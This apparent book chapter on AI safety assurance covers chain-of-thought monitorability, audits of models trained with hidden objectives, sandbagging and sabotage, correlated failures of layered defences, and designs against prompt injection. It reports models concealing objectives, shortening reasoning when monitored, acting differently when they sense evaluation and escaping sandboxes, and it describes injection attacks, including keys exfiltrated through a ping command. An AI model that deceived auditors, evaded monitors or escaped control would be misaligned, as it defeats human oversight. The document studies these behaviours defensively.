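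A model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to read because it is already in words, but a monitor reading it can catch only the plans that the model writes down. Models differ in how much they leave out. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledged that the company's new flagship model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. The technology site The Stack quotes the model card as calling the decrease "substantial" and reporting significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths. Another passage of the card, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, reports that in one evaluation, telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

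That last result comes from a single evaluation, but it is the more worrying one for assurance. If the evidence shrinks when the model has information that someone is reading, it is weakest for a model that conceals information, which is the case that matters most. OpenAI has extended its misalignment monitoring to all external use of Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. It regards the monitoring as an additional layer and alignment as the main protection. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, argues that some of the card's reassurances go beyond its evidence, including its claims that the model cannot hide messages in innocent-looking text.

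Some reasoning that a model does not write down may still be readable from its activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a technique that identifies the representations a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. The researchers call these representations the J-space and found that the model uses them for the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still held normal conversations but lost its higher-order abilities.

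This could help an auditor a lot, because a plan with several steps would probably have to pass through the J-space. But Anthropic, whose researchers did the work, also says the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. A habit of leaving awkward clauses out of contract summaries or a trained response to a trigger phrase might never appear there.

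### Anthropic's auditing experiment

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on how well auditors can find a planted fault. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams of human auditors, who did not know the objective.

The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters. If the scores have systematic errors, the language model can learn to exploit those errors instead of helping the user. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained the model to have this objective.

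The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes or for answers that end with a film recommendation. This stage did not train the model to exploit the biases. They then trained it on answers written under special instructions, and used reinforcement learning to make it exploit the biases and hide this. They left some biases out of this training to test whether the model had learned a general aim or only a list of habits. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal its objective. One of the supposed biases was that reward models give low scores to any answer that admits to such flaws, so concealment was part of the objective.

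*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study with many more models, reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to give a reliable rate. Even if they were a random sample of auditors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent.

The model's concealment was also incomplete. When it wrote the user's next message instead of its own, 1.2 per cent of samples revealed something about the biases. When it continued a text that described the assistant in the third person, 11.4 per cent did. Auditors could use both tricks without access to the weights. In the replication, which used the openly available model Llama 3.3 70B, both tricks almost stopped working after the training in concealment.

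In the replication, a feature dictionary contained a trace of the objective. One feature became active when the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places or by recommending a film. But in the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. An auditor unaware of the biases could easily have dismissed it as a chemistry feature. The researchers say they are unsure whether finding it would have helped an auditing team.

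Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, then gave the original challenge to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in only 13 per cent of runs, and it tended to stick to an early hypothesis even when it was wrong. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search over the training data were key to success, which suggests that an auditor with only the model's answers would have done worse. The researchers developed their agents on this same challenge, so the agents may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

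### Later audits with planted faults

AuditBench has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery, and others show only in certain contexts, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It had ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

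| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, from many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Messages written in the user's place, from many such prompts | 53.2% |
| Answers with the first words forced, from many such prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Answers produced while steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

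Only the steering in the last row uses the model's internals. Steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions. Other white-box tools worked better, but none matched the best black-box tools. Among models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. The hardest models were those that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, on which the agent succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time across all the tools.

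The white-box tools sometimes produced the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. One planted behaviour was to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers into the code. The feature dictionary picked out the input and output format of programming contests, a direct clue to this behaviour, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles. The dictionary helped more with a model that was selectively hostile to AI regulation. The agent found this hostility in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the dictionary, but two of the black-box tools raised the count to 15.

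These rates are not direct estimates of the chance of catching a real fault. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop on their own. The agent was also told that every model had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often it would wrongly flag a harmless one. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger model might use the same tools better.

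Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, did include harmless models. Their red team trained five models, two of which hid their abilities in tests, a practice called sandbagging. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers and missed one of the real ones. When they were allowed to train the models as part of the investigation, they got two of the five right, still slightly worse than random guessing. Five models and one team of auditors are too few to establish an error rate, and the red team was deliberately trying to fool the auditors. But the result shows that the same auditors can both flag harmless models and miss sandbaggers.

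Anthropic got a better result from an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but did not train them to hide it. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of these models and two harmless ones, and a researcher working from its output classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two but lost them when summarising thousands of transcripts. The audit used only the models' behaviour and written reasoning, so it provides little evidence about what interpretability would add if a saboteur tried to hide.

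### Proofs built from interpretability

In principle, mathematical proof could settle what an audit has missed, because a proof has to allow for the parts of the model that nobody understands. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how this works for very small models. Each model has one layer and about 8,300 weights, and must output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The researchers trained 151 models, which were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average.

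There are only about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all. The researchers wanted a proof that took less computation. They examined the models and found that each gives more attention to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to. With this explanation, they can write a proof that requires checking far fewer cases, as long as they assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

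One such proof guaranteed an average accuracy of 95.3 per cent with roughly four million times less computation than trying every input. A shorter proof, which relied more on the explanation, guaranteed only 70.2 per cent. The models were just as accurate in both cases, but the explanation did not fit them perfectly, and every mismatch lowered the accuracy that the proof could guarantee.

These gaps are the main obstacle to larger models. The unexplained part of a model looks like noise, and the researchers do not know how the noise in one part combines with the noise in the next, so the proof has to assume the worst case. Even if the real error stays small, the assumed error can grow quickly from part to part until the guarantee is worthless. Some of the shorter proofs guaranteed an accuracy of only about three in a million.

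*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up papers, but presents the method as a way to judge the quality of an explanation, not to certify commercial models. Those models are far larger than the ones in the proofs. Llama 3.3 70B has more than eight million times as many weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>5000</sup> possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, which is too many to test. A proof also needs an exact definition of success, such as giving the largest of four numbers. Claim B, that the contract summaries do not mislead staff, has no such definition.

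### The argument over access

Interpretability cannot yet show that a model has no hidden fault, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors still need white-box access. Access to the weights lets auditors calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail, which is usually more efficient than guessing. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability the developer tried to remove comes back. Access to records of the training data and methods, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, helps auditors decide where to look.

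Casper and colleagues also say that black-box methods can only show that failures exist, by finding inputs that cause them. This is too strong as it stands, because a fair random sample of inputs supports an upper limit on the failure rate without looking inside the model. They do grant that additional assumptions can change this, and fair sampling is one such assumption. Their point holds against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

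One of their examples shows how a model's internals could provide evidence that it lacks a fault. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to users' political views. Black-box tests can only produce examples of the model not doing so. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence, because the model would have nothing to base the pandering on. In practice, though, an auditor can try only some classifiers, and the information might be stored in a form that none of them detects.

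Evaluation awareness has since made the argument for access more urgent. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, auditors need a way to change what it believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports such an experiment on OpenAI's o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning, something customers cannot normally do. The model's rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when they deleted the passages that mentioned being evaluated, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages.

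Reading a model's written reasoning cannot reveal awareness of being tested that the model does not write down. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview, in which the model's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness 0.8 per cent of the time, while methods that read its activations detected unwritten awareness 6.5 per cent of the time. The second figure depends on the accuracy of those methods, and there is no independent record to check them against. Apollo Research also tests models for AI companies, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Even so, the experiment on o3 is good evidence that ordinary tests can understate how badly a model behaves when it does not think it is being tested.

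AuditBench seems to suggest the opposite, because its most successful tools were black-box. But those tools needed access that an ordinary chat window does not give, such as the ability to force the first words of an answer or remove the chat format. This access might help an auditor more than a full set of activations that nobody knows how to interpret. The hidden-objective experiment favoured auditors who could search the training data, which is not part of the model. The tools an auditor can use therefore matter more than whether the access counts as black-box or white-box.

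Sceptics doubt that any amount of access will be enough. Nanda does not expect current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, to produce highly reliable ways to check the safety of superintelligent systems. Such systems would be far more capable than the company's assistant, but his doubts carry weight because he helped found the field and has reason to be hopeful about it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision for interpretability is probably dead. Nanda still wants more work on interpretability, as one layer in a set of defences.

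Casper's group and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. White-box access can improve an audit that still falls far short of showing that a model hides nothing. They may differ on whether researchers will ever manage a thorough analysis of a large model. Casper and colleagues called this an open challenge in 2024 and hoped that feature dictionaries would help. The dictionaries' mixed results in AuditBench give some support to Nanda's more pessimistic view.

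### What a clean audit is worth

The detection rates from planted faults make it possible to estimate how much a clean audit should reassure anyone. Let *f* be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden fault, and let *d* be the probability that the audit finds the fault if it is there. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a fault after a clean result is

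*f*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *fd*)

Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hidden fault. The most successful tool in AuditBench found 58 per cent of the planted behaviours across all the models. At that detection rate, a clean audit reduces the chance of a fault to about 4.5 per cent. At the 22.2 per cent rate for the hardest models, it falls only to 8 per cent. To reduce it to one in a thousand, the audit would have to find about 99 per cent of such faults, but the same tool reached only 86.6 per cent even on the easiest group of models. Repeating the audit helps if the first one missed the fault by chance, which is probably why pooling many agents worked for Bricken and colleagues, but it does not help if the tools cannot detect that kind of fault.

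When an audit finds a problem, the result can be decisive because the auditor can confirm it by ordinary means, but there is no equivalent check when an audit finds nothing. In one of Bricken and colleagues' examples, the interpretability tools suggested that a model recommended bottled water too often. The auditing agent then tested the model's behaviour and found that it did. The model's own answers showed the bias, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting the tools.

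The third premise is therefore right about claims that a model has no hidden fault, at least for the models that companies use today. Interpretability can still help. Tlaie and Farrell describe probes that estimate from a model's activations how often it makes things up. If the supplier of the company's assistant ran a probe like this on every contract summary, staff could check the most doubtful ones against the contracts, and fewer misleading summaries would get through. The company would still need other evidence, such as a human check of a random sample, before it relied on the summaries the probe had passed.

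## Whether several layers are safer than one

The fourth premise of the sceptical argument is that layers fail together, so several are not much better than one. Developers work on the opposite assumption, that one layer can catch what another misses even if testing and inspection leave doubts about each. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, they typically combine several mitigations as complementary layers instead of relying on one.

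### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes the safeguards OpenAI applies to its models from training to public release. OpenAI had tightened its safeguards after its models got out of a sandbox in July and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, lists four layers: model alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), security and sandboxing, blocking safeguards (which stop dangerous requests and actions), and monitoring and response. OpenAI claims that these layers "reduce dependence on any single safeguard".

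OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. During training it does not yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on sandboxing and monitoring, and it keeps frontier models off the live internet. Later, employees start using the model for practical work. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal chat, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers (programs that sort requests or actions into safe and unsafe) and monitoring. After public release it depends mainly on alignment and classifiers, and on investigating suspicious users afterwards. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

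This shift is practical, because customers have little use for a model that cannot reach anything outside its sandbox. But a sandbox is ordinary software, while alignment, classifiers and much of the monitoring depend on trained models. As OpenAI gives more people access to a model, it relies more on layers that might share a weakness.

One layer has made up for the failure of another at least once. When a research model found a way around a sandbox in September 2026, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then added blocks in two layers that 日本時事新聞 describes as independent.

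David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before resigning, criticizes AI companies for deploying frontier AI with "far less redundancy and rigor" than industries such as nuclear power and aviation (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). Those industries also learned that redundant equipment can fail together, and nuclear engineers developed a simple way to calculate the effect.

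### The arithmetic of shared failures

If three layers each miss 5 per cent of attacks and fail independently, one attack in 8,000 (0.05<sup>3</sup>) will get through all three.

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses are attacks that all three miss for a shared reason, while the other misses remain independent. Engineers call the shared fraction β, the beta factor. If each layer misses a proportion *m* of attacks, the proportion that gets through all three is approximately

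β*m* + ((1 − β)*m*)<sup>3</sup>

With *m* = 0.05 and β = 0.1, this is about 0.5 per cent, roughly 40 times the figure for independent layers. Almost all of it comes from the shared misses, β*m*.

| Share of misses common to all three layers | Attacks that get through | Compared with independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125% | the same |
| 1% | 0.06% | 5 times as many |
| 10% | 0.51% | 41 times as many |
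| 50% | 2.5% | 200 times as many |
| All | 5% | 400 times as many |

These figures only partly support the sceptic. When the layers share a tenth of their misses, three layers let through about a tenth as many attacks as one layer, which is a large improvement and well worth keeping. But a developer who multiplied the three miss rates together would expect one attack in 8,000 to succeed, when in fact about one in 200 would.

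Most of the improvement comes from the second layer. One layer lets through 5 per cent of attacks, two let through 0.7 per cent and three let through 0.51 per cent. A fourth layer with the same shared weakness would reduce this only to 0.50 per cent, and adding more such layers could not bring it below that. To do better, the developer has to reduce the weakness the layers share.

### Why separately built parts fail on the same inputs

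Having different people build each layer may not prevent shared failures. Software engineers tried this approach decades ago in multiversion programming, where several teams write programs from the same specification and the system compares the programs' outputs so that one can correct another. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), explained why such programs can fail together even if the teams never communicate.

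Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input *x*. Two programs written separately both fail on that input with probability θ(*x*)<sup>2</sup>. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

mean of θ<sup>2</sup> = (mean of θ)<sup>2</sup> + variance of θ

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the square of the mean. The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

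The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose nine attacks in ten are so crude that every filter catches them, while the remaining tenth fool any given filter half the time. Each filter then misses 5 per cent of attacks. Two separately built filters together let through 2.5 per cent, whereas they would let through 0.25 per cent if their misses were independent. Three filters let through 1.25 per cent, a hundred times the independent figure. This can happen even if the filters share no code or supplier.

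John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million randomly generated tests. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the tests, roughly ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

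The experiment establishes that separate development alone does not justify multiplying failure rates. It does not show that extra versions are useless, and its tenfold excess should not be assumed to hold elsewhere, because it involved student programmers and a single problem.

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different methods, so inputs that are hard for one team may be easy for another. They replaced the variance in difficulty with the covariance between the two teams' difficulties. The covariance can be negative, in which case the two teams' programs fail together less often than they would if they failed independently. Developers can therefore gain more from adding a different kind of layer than from adding another of the same kind. For the company assistant, there is little reason to expect a filter that judges the wording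 of an email and a program that checks the recipient's address to fail on the same messages.

### Errors that language models share

Many protective layers are themselves language models trained on much of the same public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and measured how often two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. Two related Meta models did so 97 per cent of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

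These pairs are among the more striking cases, but the researchers found substantial agreement overall. It was greater between models with shared characteristics and between more accurate models. Better models may therefore not solve the problem. A newer guard model may miss fewer attacks, but the other layers may also miss a larger share of the attacks that get past it.

An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), gave 37 models a hard multiple-choice test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options. If the models had guessed at random among those nine, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most popular one. All 37 chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 did on each of six others.

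In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

That comparison is too pessimistic for security filters, because a layered defence can block an attack if only one layer detects it, whereas a majority vote needs most of the models to be right. The more relevant figure is that at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the legal questions. Even so, all 15 were wrong on 1.6 per cent, far more than if their errors had been independent. Fifteen models that were each wrong half the time, independently, would all be wrong on only 0.003 per cent of questions.

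Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer keys, which would make correct models appear to fail together. Exam questions also differ from attacks, and a guard model that misses an attack has only one way to be wrong. These studies therefore do not give a value of β for a set of filters, though they make a value of zero very implausible.

A monitor from the same family as the model it watches is an obvious concern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that an input that fools a model also fools a judge from the same provider, and that two filters that cannot read Telugu in Latin letters will both miss an attack written that way. The book doesn't measure either effect, but the mechanism is plausible. A monitor that reads the outsider's email to decide whether the assistant acted properly takes in the same hidden instruction as the assistant.

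A developer may still prefer a monitor from the same family as the assistant because it is the most capable one available. Whether that is wise depends on how often both miss the same attacks. Suppose 5 per cent of attacks succeed against the assistant. A related monitor also misses 5 per cent, and 30 per cent of those are attacks that the assistant misses too, so 1.5 per cent of attacks get past both. A much weaker monitor that misses 20 per cent of attacks, but independently of the assistant, would let only 1 per cent through. A company that compared only the monitors' individual miss rates would choose the less safe one.

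### Layers that never see the attack

Multiplying the miss rates also assumes that every layer gets a chance to detect the attack. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven parts that an attacker might target, such as its memory, its tools and its links with other agents. The survey also calls these parts layers, though they are targets and not protections. A theorem in the survey states that a control at one of them has no power to detect an attack confined to another.

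In one of Chu's examples, an agent doing an ordinary web search retrieves a document that plants false information in its long-term memory. Weeks later, that information changes what the agent does in an unrelated session. The user's request in that session is innocent, so a filter on it misses this attack 100 per cent of the time and does not lower the layers' combined miss rate.

The theorem applies only to the extent that attacks are localised. Many attacks pass through several parts of a system, so several controls have a chance to stop them. But coverage has wide gaps. Chu sorted 116 papers by the part of the agent they concern and how quickly the attack takes effect, which gave 28 combinations. Seven had no published defence, and three of those seven had documented attacks. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested attacks that build up across sessions. The exact counts are uncertain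 because Chu did the sorting alone and companies may use defences they have not published.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* simulates attacks on a layered system, using assumed rather than measured detection rates and treating the layers as independent. In the simulation, a malicious instruction that the user types gets past the model's training, an input filter and an output filter 6 per cent of the time. If the instruction is in a document that the system retrieves, the input filter hardly helps, because it checks only the user's request. Such an attack succeeds 80 per cent of the time against the model alone, 76 per cent with the input filter added and 42 per cent with both filters.

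In the simulation, a change of design brings the rate down to 4.2 per cent. One model reads the untrusted document but has no permission to act, and it passes a structured summary to another model that can act but never sees the document. The separation fails if an attacker can get an instruction through the summary. In another kind of attack, a user retrieves a document without authorisation. None of the filters in the simulation helps against this, and only access control on the document stops it.

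The company assistant has the same problem with the invoice email. If the company's input filter checks only what employees type, the outsider's email bypasses it, leaving only two of the three layers to defend against this attack.

More filters also block more legitimate work. In the book's simulation, the input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9 per cent of ordinary requests. At the company's 2,000 emails a day, that would be 98 mistaken blocks. Staff would soon ask for looser settings, which would let more attacks through.

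Layers can depend on each other in less visible ways. In *AgentKernel*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) criticise governance tools, such as Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, that run in the same computer process as the agents they control. An attacker who took over that process might defeat the agent's own safeguards and the tool's policy engine at once.

Zou and colleagues instead place four sets of checks outside the agent, covering identity, incoming content, memory and execution. They intend each set to work independently, so that a breach of one does not compromise the others. But the checks on incoming content also label how far to trust it, and the later checks use those labels. If the system labels an attacker's email as trustworthy, the memory and execution checks both rely on that error. The design may still limit the damage, but the four sets of checks are not independent in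 the sense the multiplication requires.

### Measured gains from layered classifiers

Despite these problems, layered classifiers have produced large gains in tests. Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In its 2025 tests, the first version cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent.

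Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes a stronger version that uses less compute. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. The system also combines external classifiers with probes on the model's own activations, which gives it two different kinds of evidence. In more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary production traffic.

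This is much better evidence than multiplying separate rates, because the red team attacked the combined system. But a single attack had to work on all eight questions to pass the full test, so the result does not mean that every individual question was safe.

The arrangement of the classifiers matters as well as their number. When a second classifier sees only what the first one flags, an attack gets past the pair if either misses it. Two classifiers that independently miss 5 per cent of attacks would together miss almost 10 per cent. Developers can compensate by making the first classifier very sensitive, because its false alarms only lead to a check by the second. This arrangement saves computation and avoids needless refusals, but the second classifier cannot catch attacks that the first misses, which is the backup people usually expect from layers.

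OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an even larger gain in a different test, which involved attackers who try to extract a model's private reasoning and use it to train another model. The company combines model training, classifiers, limits in its programming interface and investigations of coordinated attempts. It tested the new protections with automated attacks that adapted to them. The average success rate fell from 54.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards, so the comparison does not show how much any one layer contributed. The test was also internal, so outsiders have to take the result on trust.

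Whether a success rate of 0.2 per cent is low enough depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker who wants to train a model on the system's reasoning needs a great many samples, and one success in 500 attempts makes collecting them slow and conspicuous. But an attacker who wants one customer file needs to succeed only once, so a few hundred emails could well be enough.

Elsewhere, attackers who adapted to the whole stack have defeated layered defences built from trained models. The gains are real, but they have been shown only for the attackers tested. They are enough to reject the strongest form of the premise, that extra layers add almost nothing, but they do not justify assuming that the layers fail independently.

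### What a defender has to measure

A defender can calculate the combined miss rate without assuming independence. For three layers it is

P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed)

This formula is exact, but the later terms can differ greatly from the rates suppliers advertise. In the earlier example, where the layers share a tenth of their misses, each layer misses 5 per cent of all attacks. The second layer misses about 14 per cent of the attacks that the first missed, and the third misses about 72 per cent of those that got past both. A supplier could truthfully advertise the third layer as 95 per cent effective, yet it would stop little more than a quarter of the attacks that reached it.

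To measure these rates, the company has to record whether each layer catches each test attack, including attacks that an earlier layer would have stopped. It could run all the layers on a copy of the system, with no real customer data, and count the attacks that all of them miss. With only 600 varied attack emails, the company would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one get through all three layers if they share a tenth of their misses, compared with 7 per cent if the layers were independent. If a few attacks got through all three, that would be a strong sign of a common cause, and the company could read those emails to look for it.

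Even a good estimate of β applies only to the attacks in the test. In the example based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, three filters let through 1.25 per cent of attacks overall, but an attacker who sent only the difficult kind would get through all three one time in eight. The defender therefore needs to give a red team the same opportunity, including knowledge of the layers and time to revise its attacks. The defender should report how often the team got through the complete system, how many attempts it made, what it knew and how long it had, since a low success rate after ten minutes is weak evidence about an attacker with a month.

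OpenAI tests its training sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape the security boundaries or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. This tests the barriers together, against models about as capable as those they have to contain. But models of the same generation may miss the same weaknesses, so human testers and models from other developers would add evidence that more runs with the same models would not.

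For claim A (no customer record leaves without an employee's approval), the red team succeeds if any record gets out unapproved, whichever layers were supposed to stop it. Claim B (the contract summaries do not mislead staff) still needs a human check of a random sample, even if a second model reads each summary before an employee does, because the summaries that pass will include any errors both models missed.

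## Guarantees that do not depend on the model

The last premise of the sceptical argument is that every layer's guarantee depends on the model. The program that holds outgoing messages for approval looks like an exception, because it holds an honest reply and a stolen customer file alike and so does not have to recognise an attack. Designs and proofs from 2025 and 2026 give good reason to reject the premise for some claims, though fewer than a company might hope.

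### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, proposes that designers treat an agent's model as an operating system treats a downloaded program. The operating system restricts which files the program can open and handles every request itself, so even a malicious program can do only what the rules allow, and the operating system does not try to find out whether the program is malicious. In an agent, the rules would come from the user, the administrator or the developer, and nothing the agent reads could relax them. The argument applies whether the model is reliable, under an attacker's control or carrying a backdoor.

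Part of the case for this approach is that defences that rely on a model to recognise attacks have a poor record. Zhou and colleagues describe two studies in which attackers adapted to the defence they faced. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against prompt injection and got past each one more than 50 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences and got past all of them, most more than 90 per cent of the time, although the original evaluations of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero.

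The position paper takes its principles from decades of work on computer security. Least privilege means a component gets only the permissions its task requires. An assistant summarising a contract does not need to send email, so it should not be able to. Tamper resistance means a component cannot change the parts of the system that restrict it. The coding agent Amp lacked this protection, so a hidden instruction could get it to edit its own settings file and add commands to the list it was free to run.

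Complete mediation, the requirement that no action bypass the reference monitor, failed in an attack on DeepSeek's chat service. The attacker supplied a text file containing encoded program code, and the encoding got the code past the input filter. The model decoded it, and the victim's browser ran it and sent the attacker the token that kept the victim logged in.

Information-flow control restricts what happens to data after a component has permission to read it. The system attaches a label to each piece of data, copies the label to anything made from that data, and checks the labels before anything leaves the system. Ordinary permissions control whether the assistant may open a customer record, but not whether a sentence from that record may appear in an email.

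### Eleven attacks on real products

The position paper reviews eleven attacks on AI agents and lists the principles each one violated. Its fifth principle is that designers must allow for human error, such as a user approving a request without understanding it.

| Principle | Attacks that violated it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Information-flow control | 11 |
| Least privilege | 6 |
| Complete mediation | 3 |
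| Tamper resistance | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | 2 |

These counts come from the paper's summary table. Its descriptions of two of the attacks mention three further violations.

In one case, an attacker hid an instruction in a code file that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would read. The instruction was to collect secret keys from a settings file and then run ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable, with the keys as part of the computer's name. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for ping. A forgotten route like this would break claim A (no customer record leaves the company without an employee's approval).

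The eleven cases are not a fair sample of attacks. Ten come from Embrace The Red, a security blog listed among the authors' affiliations, and most of them involve stolen data, so it is unsurprising that all eleven violated information-flow control. People who favour the approach also classified the cases in hindsight. The cases do show that well-known products had familiar engineering failures. They are weaker evidence that the principles would have prevented the attacks, because the paper concedes for several cases that nobody yet knows how to write a policy that blocks the attack and still lets the agent do its job.

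### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) builds several of these principles into a working agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models. A planning model sees the user's request but no outside data, and a quarantined model reads outside data but cannot use tools.

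Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to answer the latest invoice query from a customer called Harlow. In a system like CaMeL, the work would go as follows:

1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds Harlow's latest email, extracts the question and the invoice number, looks up the invoice, drafts a reply and sends it to Harlow.
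2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels the text as coming from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the question and the invoice number, which keep the outside label.
4. The interpreter looks up the invoice and labels the result as customer data.
5. The quarantined model drafts the reply, which inherits the labels of everything that went into it.
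6. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels and the recipient against the policy. The policy might forbid sending customer data to anyone without the right to read it.

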